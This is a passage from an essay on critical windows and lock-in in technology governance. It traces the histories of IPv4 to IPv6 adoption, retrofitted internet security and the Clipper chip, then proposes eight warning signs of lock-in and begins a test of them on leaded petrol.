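The internet's engineers had already replaced one protocol successfully. ARPANET, the network that ARPA started in 1969, ran on an older protocol, NCP. ARPA wanted everyone on it to switch to TCP/IP, which combines the Internet Protocol with a second protocol that resends lost packets and puts the data back in order. *RFC 801* (Postel, November 1981), the official plan, gave each organisation until 1 January 1982 to start work and until 1 January 1983 to finish. In the meantime, many computers would run both protocols, and relay machines would pass traffic between those that ran only NCP and those that ran only TCP/IP.

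The host table listed 235 computers in May 1982 and 562 in August 1983, so the switch involved a few hundred machines. The network's operators blocked NCP, the old protocol, for a day in the middle of 1982 and for two days that autumn to warn anyone who was behind. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting NCP. Its contractors had to use TCP/IP to stay connected (Russell, 2013). A few sites got extra time, and the last ones took some months to finish.

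Like Sweden's drivers when they changed sides of the road, the network's users had to switch on a date set by an authority they couldn't ignore. ARPA paid for most of the research on the network and could have users cut off if they refused. No organisation has since had that power over the whole internet.

### The official standard that lost

Many governments expected to replace TCP/IP with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that the International Organization for Standardization had been developing since 1977. In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers from August 1990. European governments, IBM and other large computer companies also backed OSI.

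Russell blames OSI's failure largely on its openness. Any interested party could join the committees, and delegates argued over details as small as the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Computer engineers and telephone engineers couldn't agree on how the network should carry data, so they put both designs into the standard, which made it larger and more complicated. One participant's post from April 2026, *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, contrasts OSI's search for unanimity, which gave too many people a veto, with the "rough consensus" of the internet's engineers, who could go ahead despite a few objectors.

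TCP/IP already worked, and ARPA had paid programmers to add it to popular operating systems. The US government was therefore ordering its agencies to buy OSI while subsidising TCP/IP. Internet Hall of Fame (2015) credits TCP/IP's success to this steady funding and to the internet engineers' habit of testing working code. The Hall of Fame exists to celebrate the winners, but Russell, who is more sympathetic to OSI, gives a similar account of the funding.

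The federal order also had a large loophole because it covered what agencies bought but not what they used, according to an earlier article quoted in *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022). Network administrators could buy OSI-compliant equipment and keep running TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in the mid-1990s.

The internet had about 2,000 computers in October 1985. The Defense Department might still have forced its own users to move to OSI, but few OSI products were finished. By October 1989 the internet had about 159,000 computers. That year the OSI supporter Brian Carpenter gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and got a standing ovation. The easiest time to switch had passed before the replacement was ready, which is a variant of Collingridge's dilemma. But many of the people who stayed with TCP/IP preferred it, which weakens the case as evidence of lock-in.

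### The first address crisis

*How We Measure* (Huston, 2025) reports that by 1990 the internet was doubling in size every year, and engineers expected to run out of one kind of address block by 1994. Geoff Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Blocks came in only three sizes. A small block had 256 addresses and a medium one had 65,536, so an organisation with 2,000 computers would typically take a medium block and leave 97 percent of it unused.

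In June 1992 the board that oversaw the internet's technical work proposed replacing IPv4 with a protocol based on OSI's, which had much longer addresses. The board's chairman, Lyman Chapin, made a critical-window claim when he argued that the usual practice of letting several proposals compete would take too long, because the internet might collapse under its own growth first. The engineers rejected the proposal in July, in what Russell calls a "palace revolt", and took authority over standards away from the board.

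Engineers changed the rules to allow address blocks of many more sizes, so the organisation with 2,000 computers could now get 2,048 addresses. This and a new way of sharing addresses postponed the crisis for well over a decade. Huston argued in December 1994 that waste was perhaps a bigger reason for wanting a new protocol than any real lack of addresses, and he repeats the passage in *IPv4 address markets* (Huston, 2021).

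The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open group that writes the internet's standards, thought that IPv4's 4.3 billion addresses would eventually be too few. In 1994 it chose a successor with 128-bit addresses, IPv6, and it published the first specification in December 1995. Its engineers forecast that IPv4 addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011. The central pool ran out in early 2011, within the forecast range, but almost nobody had moved to IPv6 by then.

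### Why almost nobody moved

IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long and don't fit in the address fields of an IPv4 packet, so a computer with only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv6. Huston described IPv6 as "just IP, with larger addresses", and it offered users nothing new that they would notice. To get rid of IPv4, the owners of computers and networks would have to run both protocols until nearly everyone else had added IPv6 too.

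An internet provider adding IPv6 in 2005 would have had to pay for equipment, testing and training. All its customers would still have needed IPv4 to reach websites that had only IPv4, so the provider would have saved hardly any addresses. Website owners had little to gain either, because the few visitors with IPv6 nearly all had IPv4 as well. Providers and website owners each had good reason to wait for the other. The largest saving comes when everyone can drop IPv4, and those who adopt IPv6 last get it too.

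People can run both protocols at once, which buyers in Arthur's model can't do. This makes a gradual change possible, but it also means that people who keep using only the old protocol lose very little.

Address sharing made it even easier to keep using the old standard. With network address translation (NAT), a home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When a laptop contacts a website, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public one, marks the packet with a port number, and records which private address that number belongs to. The website replies to that port, and the router looks up which device should receive the reply. A port number has 16 bits, so the router has about 65,000 to use, and one public address can serve a whole household or office. Mobile companies use the same method to share addresses among many customers.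 According to *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026), more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion public addresses.

But a device behind NAT normally has to start any connection itself, because outside devices can't reach it first. This hardly matters for watching videos or reading websites, but it makes direct connections between two homes much harder. Huston notes that applications that couldn't work behind NAT have died out. Nobody has a good estimate of what they would have been worth.

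The installed base blocks even small changes to IPv4. IPv4's designers set aside one-sixteenth of all addresses, about 268 million, for future use. When engineers looked into releasing these addresses in 2008, they found that many existing computers and routers couldn't handle them. Fixing that would have taken about as much effort as working on IPv6 and would have postponed the shortage only slightly, so the proposals lapsed.

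### Half the users, after thirty years

The longest record comes from Google, which measures the share of its users who connect over IPv6. These are rounded figures for about the end of each year:

| Year | IPv6 share | Year | IPv6 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1% | 2019 | 30% |
| 2013 | 3% | 2020 | 34% |
| 2014 | 5% | 2021 | 37% |
| 2015 | 10% | 2022 | 42% |
| 2016 | 16% | 2023 | 45% |
| 2017 | 22% | 2024 | 47% |
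| 2018 | 26% | 2025 | 49% |

When Google's measure of IPv6 use passed 8 percent, York (2015) wrote in *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6* that IPv6 was "on the trajectory where it is just going to happen". He was right, but adoption has been slow. Google's figure first exceeded 50 percent on 28 March 2026 (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*).

APNIC gets a lower number by a different method. It places 25 to 30 million online advertisements a day, each with a script that has the viewer's browser fetch several items, one of them available only over IPv6. It then weights the results by the number of internet users in each country. This gave 42 percent in April 2026, and APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes most of the gap between this and Google's figure to the weighting. Google also measures very little traffic from China, where the government blocks it, but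 including China would probably raise Google's figure by only about five points, even using China's own figures.

Estimates of IPv6 adoption in China depend heavily on the definition used. An official report put 77 percent of Chinese internet users on IPv6 in December 2025, according to Gong (2026) in Xinhua's *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* ("China's active IPv6 users reach 869 million"). APNIC's tests found 54 percent. The same official report put the IPv6 share of Chinese network traffic at only about 35 percent in June 2026.

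The network engineer Randy Bush objects that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), he points to a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass traffic to one another and about 10 percent of that traffic is IPv6. But large video companies keep copies of popular films inside internet providers' own networks, which means much of the IPv6 traffic never reaches an exchange. Websites are also behind, with about 32 percent of all sites and 44 percent of the top million using IPv6 in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *IPv6 popularity broken down by Ranking*.

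IPv6 adoption varies widely by country. Ford puts it at 73 percent in France, 72 in India, 17 in Italy, 10 in Spain and 4 in Egypt. Brazil reached 60 percent on 28 October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*.

A shortage of IPv4 addresses explains some of this. India has 0.03 per person and the United States has 4.67. When Reliance Jio built a new mobile network in India, it had no large IPv4 business to protect and found it cheaper to build around IPv6. But France has almost twice as many IPv4 addresses per person as Spain and seven times the IPv6 use, so shortage can't be the whole explanation. A handful of large providers serve most people in a typical country, so a decision by two or three of them can greatly change national IPv6 use.

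### What an old address is worth

Since the registries ran short of IPv4 addresses, organisations that need them have mostly bought or leased them from others. A buyer won't pay more for an address than it would cost to do without it, by sharing existing addresses more or moving to IPv6. The price is therefore a rough measure of how much people still depend on IPv4.

Before 2016 an address cost just under $10. The price had doubled by the start of 2019 and climbed to between $45 and $60 by the end of 2021. It has since fallen to an average of about $22 in January 2026, and one large block sold for $9 an address. Huston thinks Amazon and other cloud companies drove the boom by stocking up, and that demand slumped once they had enough.

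At $22 each, the 33 million addresses that changed hands in 2025 would have been worth about $730 million, though the true total is probably lower because large blocks sell at a discount. That is a small amount for an industry of this size, which helps explain why so many companies are in no hurry to switch. But the figure excludes their spending on address-sharing equipment and on running two protocols, which is probably much higher.

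The falling price of IPv4 addresses may mean that IPv6 is taking over, or that address sharing works well enough for people to manage without IPv6. It does show that IPv4 is still needed. Huston expects that if most networks could do without IPv4, holders would rush to sell and the market would quickly collapse.

### Too late, or only more expensive?

Callon's 1980 advice holds up best of the early warnings. The number of computers on the internet grew from 213 in August 1981 to 992,000 in July 1992, so each year of delay roughly doubled the number of machines to change. There was a period when lengthening the addresses would have taken little work, and it had ended by the early 1990s.

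It is less clear whether Cerf should have taken the advice. He knew of the better option, which would make this one of the avoidable mistakes that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare. But he was running an experiment that might well have failed, and TCP/IP could have lost its head start over OSI if he had delayed it by a year or two. It is harder to excuse the lack of a plan for the later version that Cerf was counting on to fix the problem. Nobody had set a date for that version or made anyone responsible for it, and IPv4 had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews.

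Chapin's claim in 1992 that there was no time for competing proposals was false. Easier fixes made the unallocated addresses last another 19 years. Adopting the OSI-based protocol that summer might still have helped, since the internet had about a million computers then and roughly ten times as many by early 1996. But the OSI protocol was just as incompatible with IPv4 as IPv6 was, so people would have had the same reasons to put off switching.

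The window was therefore partly real. Once the network had grown, the address format was very expensive to change, but it could still be changed. Moving half of the users took thirty years, and almost none of them have been able to give up IPv4 completely. Google's and APNIC's figures for IPv6 use have both risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace everyone would have IPv6 some time in the early 2040s, but the remaining users may well move more slowly than those who have already switched.

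Some operators are dropping IPv4 sooner where, like ARPA in 1983, they control every machine. In November 2026 Google began offering customers computing clusters that run on IPv6 alone and use a translator to reach services that still have only IPv4. One reason, according to *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026), is that a large AI system can use up even the private IPv4 addresses before it runs out of computing power or electricity.

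## Internet security: protections added after the design was fixed

Changing the internet's address format has been slow because two computers need a common format to communicate. Security ought to be easier, since engineers can often add it on top of the old protocols. Yet people now often cite the internet's weak security as a warning about AI. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to lead a study of how to govern the most advanced models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the internet's early designers wrote its protocols for a small, trusted community, and that policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time even though researchers warned of the risks. By the time the internet had become commercial, the report says, its flaws "had effectively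 become locked in", and the opportunity to secure the foundations "had passed". It concludes that the chance to govern AI well may not last indefinitely either.

This is a claim of technical lock-in. If it is right, later attempts to secure the internet should have failed or been prohibitively expensive.

### What the 1988 worm cost

Their main example is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988, and by their account it compromised 5 to 10 percent of the internet's computers within a day. The upper figure is poorly supported. The investigative agency of the US Congress (GAO 1989) traced the usual count of 6,000 computers, out of about 60,000, to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although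 the share of vulnerable machines varied from site to site. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network put the number at 1,000 to 3,000, or roughly 2 to 5 percent.

Estimates of the damage in dollars, which the California report leaves out, are even less reliable. *The NSA versus Morris* (Botezatu, 2008) credited GAO with a range of $10 million to $100 million, but GAO printed a Harvard researcher's estimate of $100,000 to $10 million. In the same GAO document, NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory put their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, so if those figures are right, even the low end of the researcher's range is too low. Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and computer security expert, estimated $2 million (Galperin, 1988, *Computer `Virus' Infects Nation With Built-In Wile*).

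The worm is weak evidence that the internet's design was locked in. It spread over the networks, but it got into computers by exploiting flaws in two programs that ran on many Unix machines, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users move between computers without typing a password. Programmers at Berkeley had posted repairs for both flaws by late the next day, and most sites had removed the worm within two days. GAO was more concerned about two problems that better protocols would not have solved: several manufacturers had reportedly supplied no repairs more than a month later, and nobody was responsible for the security of the internet as a whole.

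Bommasani and colleagues also write that consumers lose the equivalent of 0.9 to 4.1 percent of American GDP a year. Their source, *Cybercrime Losses* (Thomas 2020), estimates losses to businesses and leaves out crimes against individuals. Its range, $168 billion to $770 billion for 2016, is based on a 2005 survey that fewer than a quarter of 36,000 businesses answered. The low figure assumes the businesses that didn't answer lost nothing, and the high figure assumes they lost as much, on average, as those that did. Thomas also counted embezzlement and fraud committed by computer, much of which would have happened on a well-designed internet too. The losses are probably large, but nobody knows what share of them comes from the internet's original design.

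### Encrypting the web

The better test of lock-in is whether people managed to add security later, and on the web they did. Browsers originally fetched pages with HTTP, which sends everything in readable form, so anyone along the route can read or alter a page. HTTPS encrypts the traffic, and a certificate from a trusted organisation lets the browser check that it has reached the right site.

Netscape added HTTPS to its browser in the mid-1990s, but for years most sites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Google's Chrome in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent by about 2020.

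Unlike early adopters of IPv6, who gained almost nothing, a website owner could benefit from HTTPS without waiting for others, because every browser already supported it. Chromium Blog's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016) attributes years of delay to the difficulty of moving existing sites. The cost of certificates and the work of installing and renewing them also discouraged owners. In late 2015 a non-profit service, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates automatically.

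Browser makers then pressured the sites that had not moved to HTTPS. Chrome started labelling all HTTP pages "Not secure" in 2018. In October 2026 it began asking all users by default for permission before making an insecure connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Because Chrome updates itself, one company's decision can reach most of the world's web users within weeks. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's. Millions of routers use the same address, 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner who could be issued a certificate.

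Building encryption into the internet's underlying protocols might not have worked better. The first IPv6 specification, in 1995, required full implementations to support packet encryption. Few people used it on the open internet, and in 2011 engineers reduced the requirement to a recommendation. HTTPS succeeded as a separate layer that website owners could add one site at a time.

The delay still did permanent harm. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that intelligence agencies had been collecting internet traffic in bulk, and later upgrades could not undo that collection.

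### Protections that need two sides

The domain name system, or DNS, turns a name such as example.com into an IP address. DNSSEC adds digital signatures that show whether an answer is genuine. It works only if the domain's owner signs the domain and the resolver, the machine that looks up names for users, checks the signature, so neither gains much until the other acts. Engineers signed the top level of the system in 2010. By 2025 about 36 percent of lookups went through resolvers that check signatures, but owners had properly signed only 7 percent of domains, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026).

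Signing also carries a risk for domain owners, because a domain with a faulty signature becomes unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks it, while an unsigned domain works normally. And simpler fixes have reduced the need for DNSSEC, much as address sharing did for IPv6. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a fast way to plant false answers in resolvers, which at the time meant guessing one of about 65,000 numbers. Software makers responded by having resolvers also randomize their port numbers, which raised the possible combinations to as many as 4 billion. HTTPS helps too, because an impostor who misdirects a browser usually lacks the right certificate.

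DNSSEC has spread where someone changed the incentives. About 60 percent of Dutch domains had it by early 2023, which CircleID (2023) attributes partly to financial rewards. Several national registries now set up much of it automatically. The registry for .com, which has 42 percent of the world's domains, needs permission from ICANN, the body that oversees domain names, to do the same. Engineers published guidelines in 2026 that should make approval easier.

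Routing has a similar problem. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and for decades they had no good way to check these announcements. In February 2008, Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube within Pakistan, but accidentally announced itself worldwide as the route to YouTube and cut off the site for many people for about two hours. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record.

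Publishing a record is easy and safe. Records covered most IPv4 routes for the first time on 1 May 2024 (Madory and Snijders, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, 2024), and by June 2026 they covered 67% of routes overall (Ipregistry, *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, 2026). Rejecting routes is riskier, and operators often put it off for fear of dropping legitimate traffic (APNIC, *Routing security in APAC*, 2026). Not every network has to do it, because a false route can't spread far once most of the largest carriers reject it.

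Priorities seem to explain some of the delay. Chinese networks published records for the vast majority of their routes within weeks, according to Kentik. But these records only show which network a route should end at, so an attacker can still pretend to be a stop along the way. A newer kind of record helps with this, but only about 0.5 percent of networks had one by early 2026, according to *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (APNIC, 2026).

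A few large companies got more email senders to adopt protections by requiring them. The 1982 standard lets senders put any address they like in the "from" line. Engineers later added three checks: SPF lists the servers that may send a domain's mail, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner specify what receivers should do with mail that fails. Many senders ignored them until February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk senders. Google said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65 percent that year. The requirement still leaves a large gap, because senders can meet it with a DMARC setting that specifies no action against forgeries.

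### Old equipment in the middle

A connection can fail even when both ends support a new protocol, because a firewall or monitoring device between them drops traffic it doesn't recognise. This happened so often in trials of TLS 1.3, the newest version of the encryption behind HTTPS, that its designers made it look like version 1.2. Browsers label the connection as 1.2 and put the real version number in a field that older devices ignore. This worked, and TLS 1.3 and QUIC, a newer protocol that uses it, accounted for about 94 percent of the web traffic that the network company Cloudflare handled in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

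The move to quantum-resistant encryption ran into the same trouble. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the method that browsers and websites have long used to agree on a secret key. The main replacement requires the browser to send 1,184 bytes instead of 32, so the browser's opening message no longer fits in one packet. Some equipment failed when Chrome turned the new method on by default in 2024.

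Adoption of quantum-resistant encryption has been fast anyway, because browser makers and companies like Cloudflare can upgrade both ends of a connection without anyone else's permission. The quantum-resistant share of human web traffic on Cloudflare's network rose from 29 percent at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) to 52 percent by December (Cloudflare, 2025). Companies' internal systems and old devices will take longer.

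Delay in adopting post-quantum encryption does irreversible damage, because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. No later upgrade will protect traffic that has already been recorded. These recordings accumulate with every year of delay, like CFCs in the atmosphere, although many secrets lose their value with age. A new US executive order sets a 2030 deadline for the switch, and Cloudflare has moved its own target to 2029 because of advances in quantum computing, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

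The California report's window was therefore only partly real. Early choices made security slower and more expensive to add, especially for domain names and routing. But most of the progress came after 2002, the date of the last study in the report's account of how the flaws became locked in, so the opportunity had not passed by then.

### The chip with a spare key

In the 1990s, US officials made nearly the opposite claim about a critical window. They feared that strong encryption would soon be everywhere, and that police would no longer be able to listen in on criminals unless the government secured access first. Their concern became urgent in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that would let ordinary customers encrypt phone calls.

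The Clinton administration responded in April 1993 by announcing the Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's permanent key. For each call, the chips used a temporary key and sent an encrypted copy of it with the conversation. Police with legal authority could record the call, get both halves of the permanent key, and use them to recover the temporary one. AT&T agreed to put Clipper in its device.

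Few people wanted a phone that the government held a spare key to. The scheme was also voluntary, so criminals could buy something else. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the encrypted copy of the key with only a 16-bit number. A caller could try random data until some passed the check, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then make a normal call that the police couldn't decrypt. The government bought most of the phones, and the plan had effectively failed by 1996.

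Export controls lasted longer. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and from 1992 companies could easily get permission to export only software with keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one in eight days using spare computers. Netscape's American version had 128-bit keys, which allow roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities. The controls discouraged companies from building strong encryption into products for the world market while the web was still small, and so contributed to the weakness that the California report attributes to early design.

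Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and programmers challenged the rules in court as limits on free speech. The government loosened the controls in 1996 and dropped most of them in January 2000. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak keys, and that an attacker could trick a site and a browser into using one.

### Strong encryption spread anyway

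In 1997 Louis Freeh, the FBI director, told senators that widespread encryption without police access would devastate the fight against crime. Such encryption spread more slowly than he expected. In 2013 American officials encountered encryption in only 41 of 3,576 authorised wiretaps, and they couldn't break it in nine of those. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones by default in a way it couldn't undo, and in 2016 WhatsApp finished doing the same for messages between its billion users.

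By then police had other sources of evidence, including location records and cloud backups. The FBI ran its own encrypted phone service, Anom, and read some 27 million messages from customers who thought it was secure. Encryption has blocked some investigations, but "devastate" overstated the effect.

Governments also kept seeking access to encrypted data. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. Britain in 2016 and Australia in 2018 passed laws that let officials order companies to help them get access. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers, and the American government objected to the order.

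So the officials' window was partly real too. Nobody can recall published encryption software, and a determined criminal can always install some. But that was already true in 1993, when Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had been circulating for two years. Governments can still make decisions about access to ordinary people's data, because a few companies control most phones and messaging services and can be pressured. The same kind of concentration let browser makers spread HTTPS.

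Congress did secure government access to phone networks early, through a 1994 law that made phone companies build in the ability to carry out wiretaps. The law didn't make them decrypt messages for which they had no key. The wiretap requirement was still in force in late 2024, when American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies. The hackers reportedly reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials from the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency advised Americans to use encrypted calls and messages.

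## Signs that an early choice will lock in

People revised most of the early choices in these cases, but this took from two and a half years to more than thirty. Each row of the table below covers one window claim. The dates mark different kinds of events (a new treaty, a completed recall, reaching half of all users), so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Case | Claim | Lock-in at stake | Years until major revision | Cost of revision or delay | What persisted | Verdict |
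|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Nobody could recall spliced bacteria | Physical | 2½ (NIH rules, 1976–78) | At most two or three years' delay to research | Rules based on technique, for 50 years | False for K-12, untestable for hardier organisms |
| CFCs | Delay would add damage lasting decades | Physical | 3 (treaty, 1987–90), after 13 years without one | Over $3.8 billion in aid by 2018, plus industry's costs | The gas, and the feedstock exemption | Partly real |
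| Nuclear tests | Governments missed a full ban in 1963 | Institutional | 33 (1963–96) | Roughly 1,500 more tests | Vetoes over a full ban | Probably false |
| GM plants | Nobody could recall released genes | Physical | 8 (StarLink recall) | $110 million settlement, plus food recalls | Engineered bentgrass | False for StarLink, true so far for bentgrass |
| GM industry | Europe would lose it by hesitating | Institutional | 25 (EU law, 2001–26) | €443–929 million a year for EU farmers | Much of the research stayed in America | Partly real so far |
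| Internet addresses | Longer addresses had to come before growth | Technical | About 30, for half of users | Two protocols side by side, total unknown | IPv4 | Partly real |
| Internet security | Early flaws became locked in | Technical | About 25, for web encryption | Unknown | Unsigned domain names | Partly real |

People kept some power to act in all of these cases, but they lost control of whatever built up while they waited, such as CFCs in the air or an engineered gene in wild grass. The fastest revisions came where one agency director could approve a change, or where a two-thirds majority could bind every party to a treaty. The American rules for GM crops are an exception, because a single department controlled them but took 33 years to replace them.

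Eight features help to explain the differences, and people can check most of them while a technology is still new.

### What builds up

Harm is hardest to undo when its cause accumulates or reproduces, because the harm can then persist or grow after the activity stops. The relevant measure for a chemical is how long it lasts in the environment, and for an organism it is whether the average plant or cell leaves at least one surviving descendant without human help. CFC-12, which has a lifetime of about 100 years, is the clearest supporting case. K-12 bacteria are a counterexample, since they multiplied easily in a dish but couldn't sustain their numbers outside it. An organism's reproduction therefore has to be measured in the environment it might escape to.

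Growth in the installed base matters if it is faster than people can replace what is already there. Doubling time is a simple measure of that growth. The early internet roughly doubled every year, so engineers who spent two years on a new address format would have had about four times as many machines to change when they finished. But a large base isn't always a barrier. Encryption went from a minority of page visits in Chrome to nearly all of them in about five years, even though the web was by then far bigger than in the 1990s.

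### Who has to move

A change spreads faster if one party can make it alone and benefit at once. One measure of this is the share of the eventual benefit that the first adopter would get if nobody followed. A website owner who adopted HTTPS got most of it, while an internet provider that adopted IPv6 in 2005 got almost none. ARPANET's users couldn't usefully switch alone either, but nearly all of them changed protocol in little more than a year because ARPA paid for the network and set a date.

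Anyone can count the veto players by finding out who must consent to a change, though some have no formal veto but can block a change in practice, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff probably could in 1963. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 specific countries and is still not in force after thirty years. But the NIH's choice to regulate a technique lasted half a century, even though the agency could have changed it without asking Congress.

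A revision procedure helps most if it sets a date, makes someone responsible for the evidence, and allows a decision without unanimity. Anyone can check for these by reading the text. The Montreal Protocol has all three, and governments strengthened it 18 months after it took effect. The 1963 test ban treaty also had an amendment procedure, but any of the three original parties could block a change.

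### What keeps the question open

A partial fix can remove the pressure for a complete one. The warning sign is that protest, campaign money and press coverage fall by more than the harm does. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had this effect because it moved nuclear tests underground, where the public couldn't see them, even though they became more frequent. The Montreal Protocol also began as a partial fix, a 50 percent cut, but within three years governments agreed to replace it with a full phase-out. Ozone had kept disappearing over Antarctica every spring, whereas most of the fallout stopped after the test ban.

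Substitutes make an early choice easier to abandon, especially if they are cheap, work as well as the original, and can be mixed with it. American spray-can makers had a substitute for CFCs in the 1970s and gave them up years before refrigerator makers, who had none. But engineers had IPv6 as a substitute for IPv4 by 1995, and most network operators ignored it for twenty years.

Lock-in also depends on whether people with no stake in the answer keep producing evidence after the decision. Useful measures are the number of independent data series, who funds them, and when the funding ends. The British Antarctic Survey found the ozone hole because it had kept measuring ozone at the same station for decades. In Europe's dispute over GM maize, however, several governments opposed the crop even though three scientific committees had found it safe.

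This list can't be used to calculate the probability that a technology will lock in. If a technology shows six of the eight signs, that doesn't mean it has a 75 percent chance of locking in. Eight yes-or-no signs allow 256 combinations, and the table has only seven rows. With so many signs and so few cases, it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards.

### Collingridge's criteria and carbon lock-in

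Collingridge responded to his dilemma by favouring decisions that people can easily correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, under which a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can repair quickly and cheaply. Collingridge considered favouring such decisions equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open, and he accepted that all three usually cost more.

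He also looked for warning signs in the technology itself, which Genus and Stirling list as long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power stations, tower blocks and the space shuttle. They don't fit internet addresses well. By the 1990s the internet consisted largely of small computers that owners replaced every few years, but its address format was extremely hard to change because all the computers had to use the same one.

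Collingridge's criteria cover lasting harm, evidence and the cost of switching, but they deal less with the legal procedure for changing a decision. In a later book he even wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes may well prevent large mistakes before a decision, but they can also stop people from correcting a mistake after the decision is made, as with the 1963 treaty.

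Croy's main objection is that people can't decide how much to spend on monitoring and flexibility without some idea of how serious their mistakes will be, and Collingridge thought nobody could know this at an early stage. Nobody in 1908, for instance, could have budgeted for monitoring car exhaust without knowing that it would become a problem. Croy would settle for keeping some correctable options among those under development. His objection also applies to the eight signs. Someone can look up a gas's lifetime or count veto players without forecasting anything, but these facts show only how hard a choice would be to undo, not whether anyone will need to undo it.

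Research on fossil fuels is more quantitative. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) describes three sources of lock-in that reinforce one another: equipment, institutions and habits. It reports a study that rated each type of equipment by its lifetime, the carbon price needed to make early replacement worthwhile, and the resistance that replacement would meet. Lifetime and switching cost have to be measured separately, because longer-lasting equipment can take a lower carbon price to replace. A coal power station can run for more than 50 years, but a price of up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide would make early replacement worthwhile. Petrol and diesel cars wear out sooner, but replacing them early would take a price above $1,000.

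Estimates of how much is locked in also depend heavily on what people will do later. According to the same review, the world's existing power stations would emit 98 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each ran for 20 years, 307 billion if each ran for 40, and 578 billion if each ran for 60. Governments can influence when power stations close, so these estimates depend partly on predictions about politics.

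Seto and colleagues argue that institutional lock-in is usually deliberate, because the winners of a political fight design rules to protect what they have won. In Arthur's model, by contrast, a technology wins through a lucky early lead. Deliberate lock-in can also serve a good purpose. Power companies tried to overturn Germany's support for renewable energy, and their failure reassured investors, who then built more renewable capacity.

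Goldstein et al. (2022) say in *Unlocking lock-in and path dependency* that researchers have applied the idea of lock-in too little beyond infrastructure. The older cases help because in them we can distinguish a thing, such as CFCs in the air, from the rule that governs it.

### A test on leaded petrol

None of the eight signs came from the history of leaded petrol, so that case provides a rough test of them. It tests only this list, because Collingridge himself had used lead in petrol as an example and supervised a thesis on its removal in the United States (McEvoy, 1979). Anyone who applies the signs today also knows what happened to leaded petrol, so hindsight may affect their judgment.

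In the early 1920s, General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that about a dozen workers who made the additive had died by 1925. New York State banned leaded petrol, and the US surgeon general called a conference in May 1925 to discuss the danger to the public.

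The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson argued that there was a critical window for acting on leaded petrol. He expected lead poisoning to develop so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales while a committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

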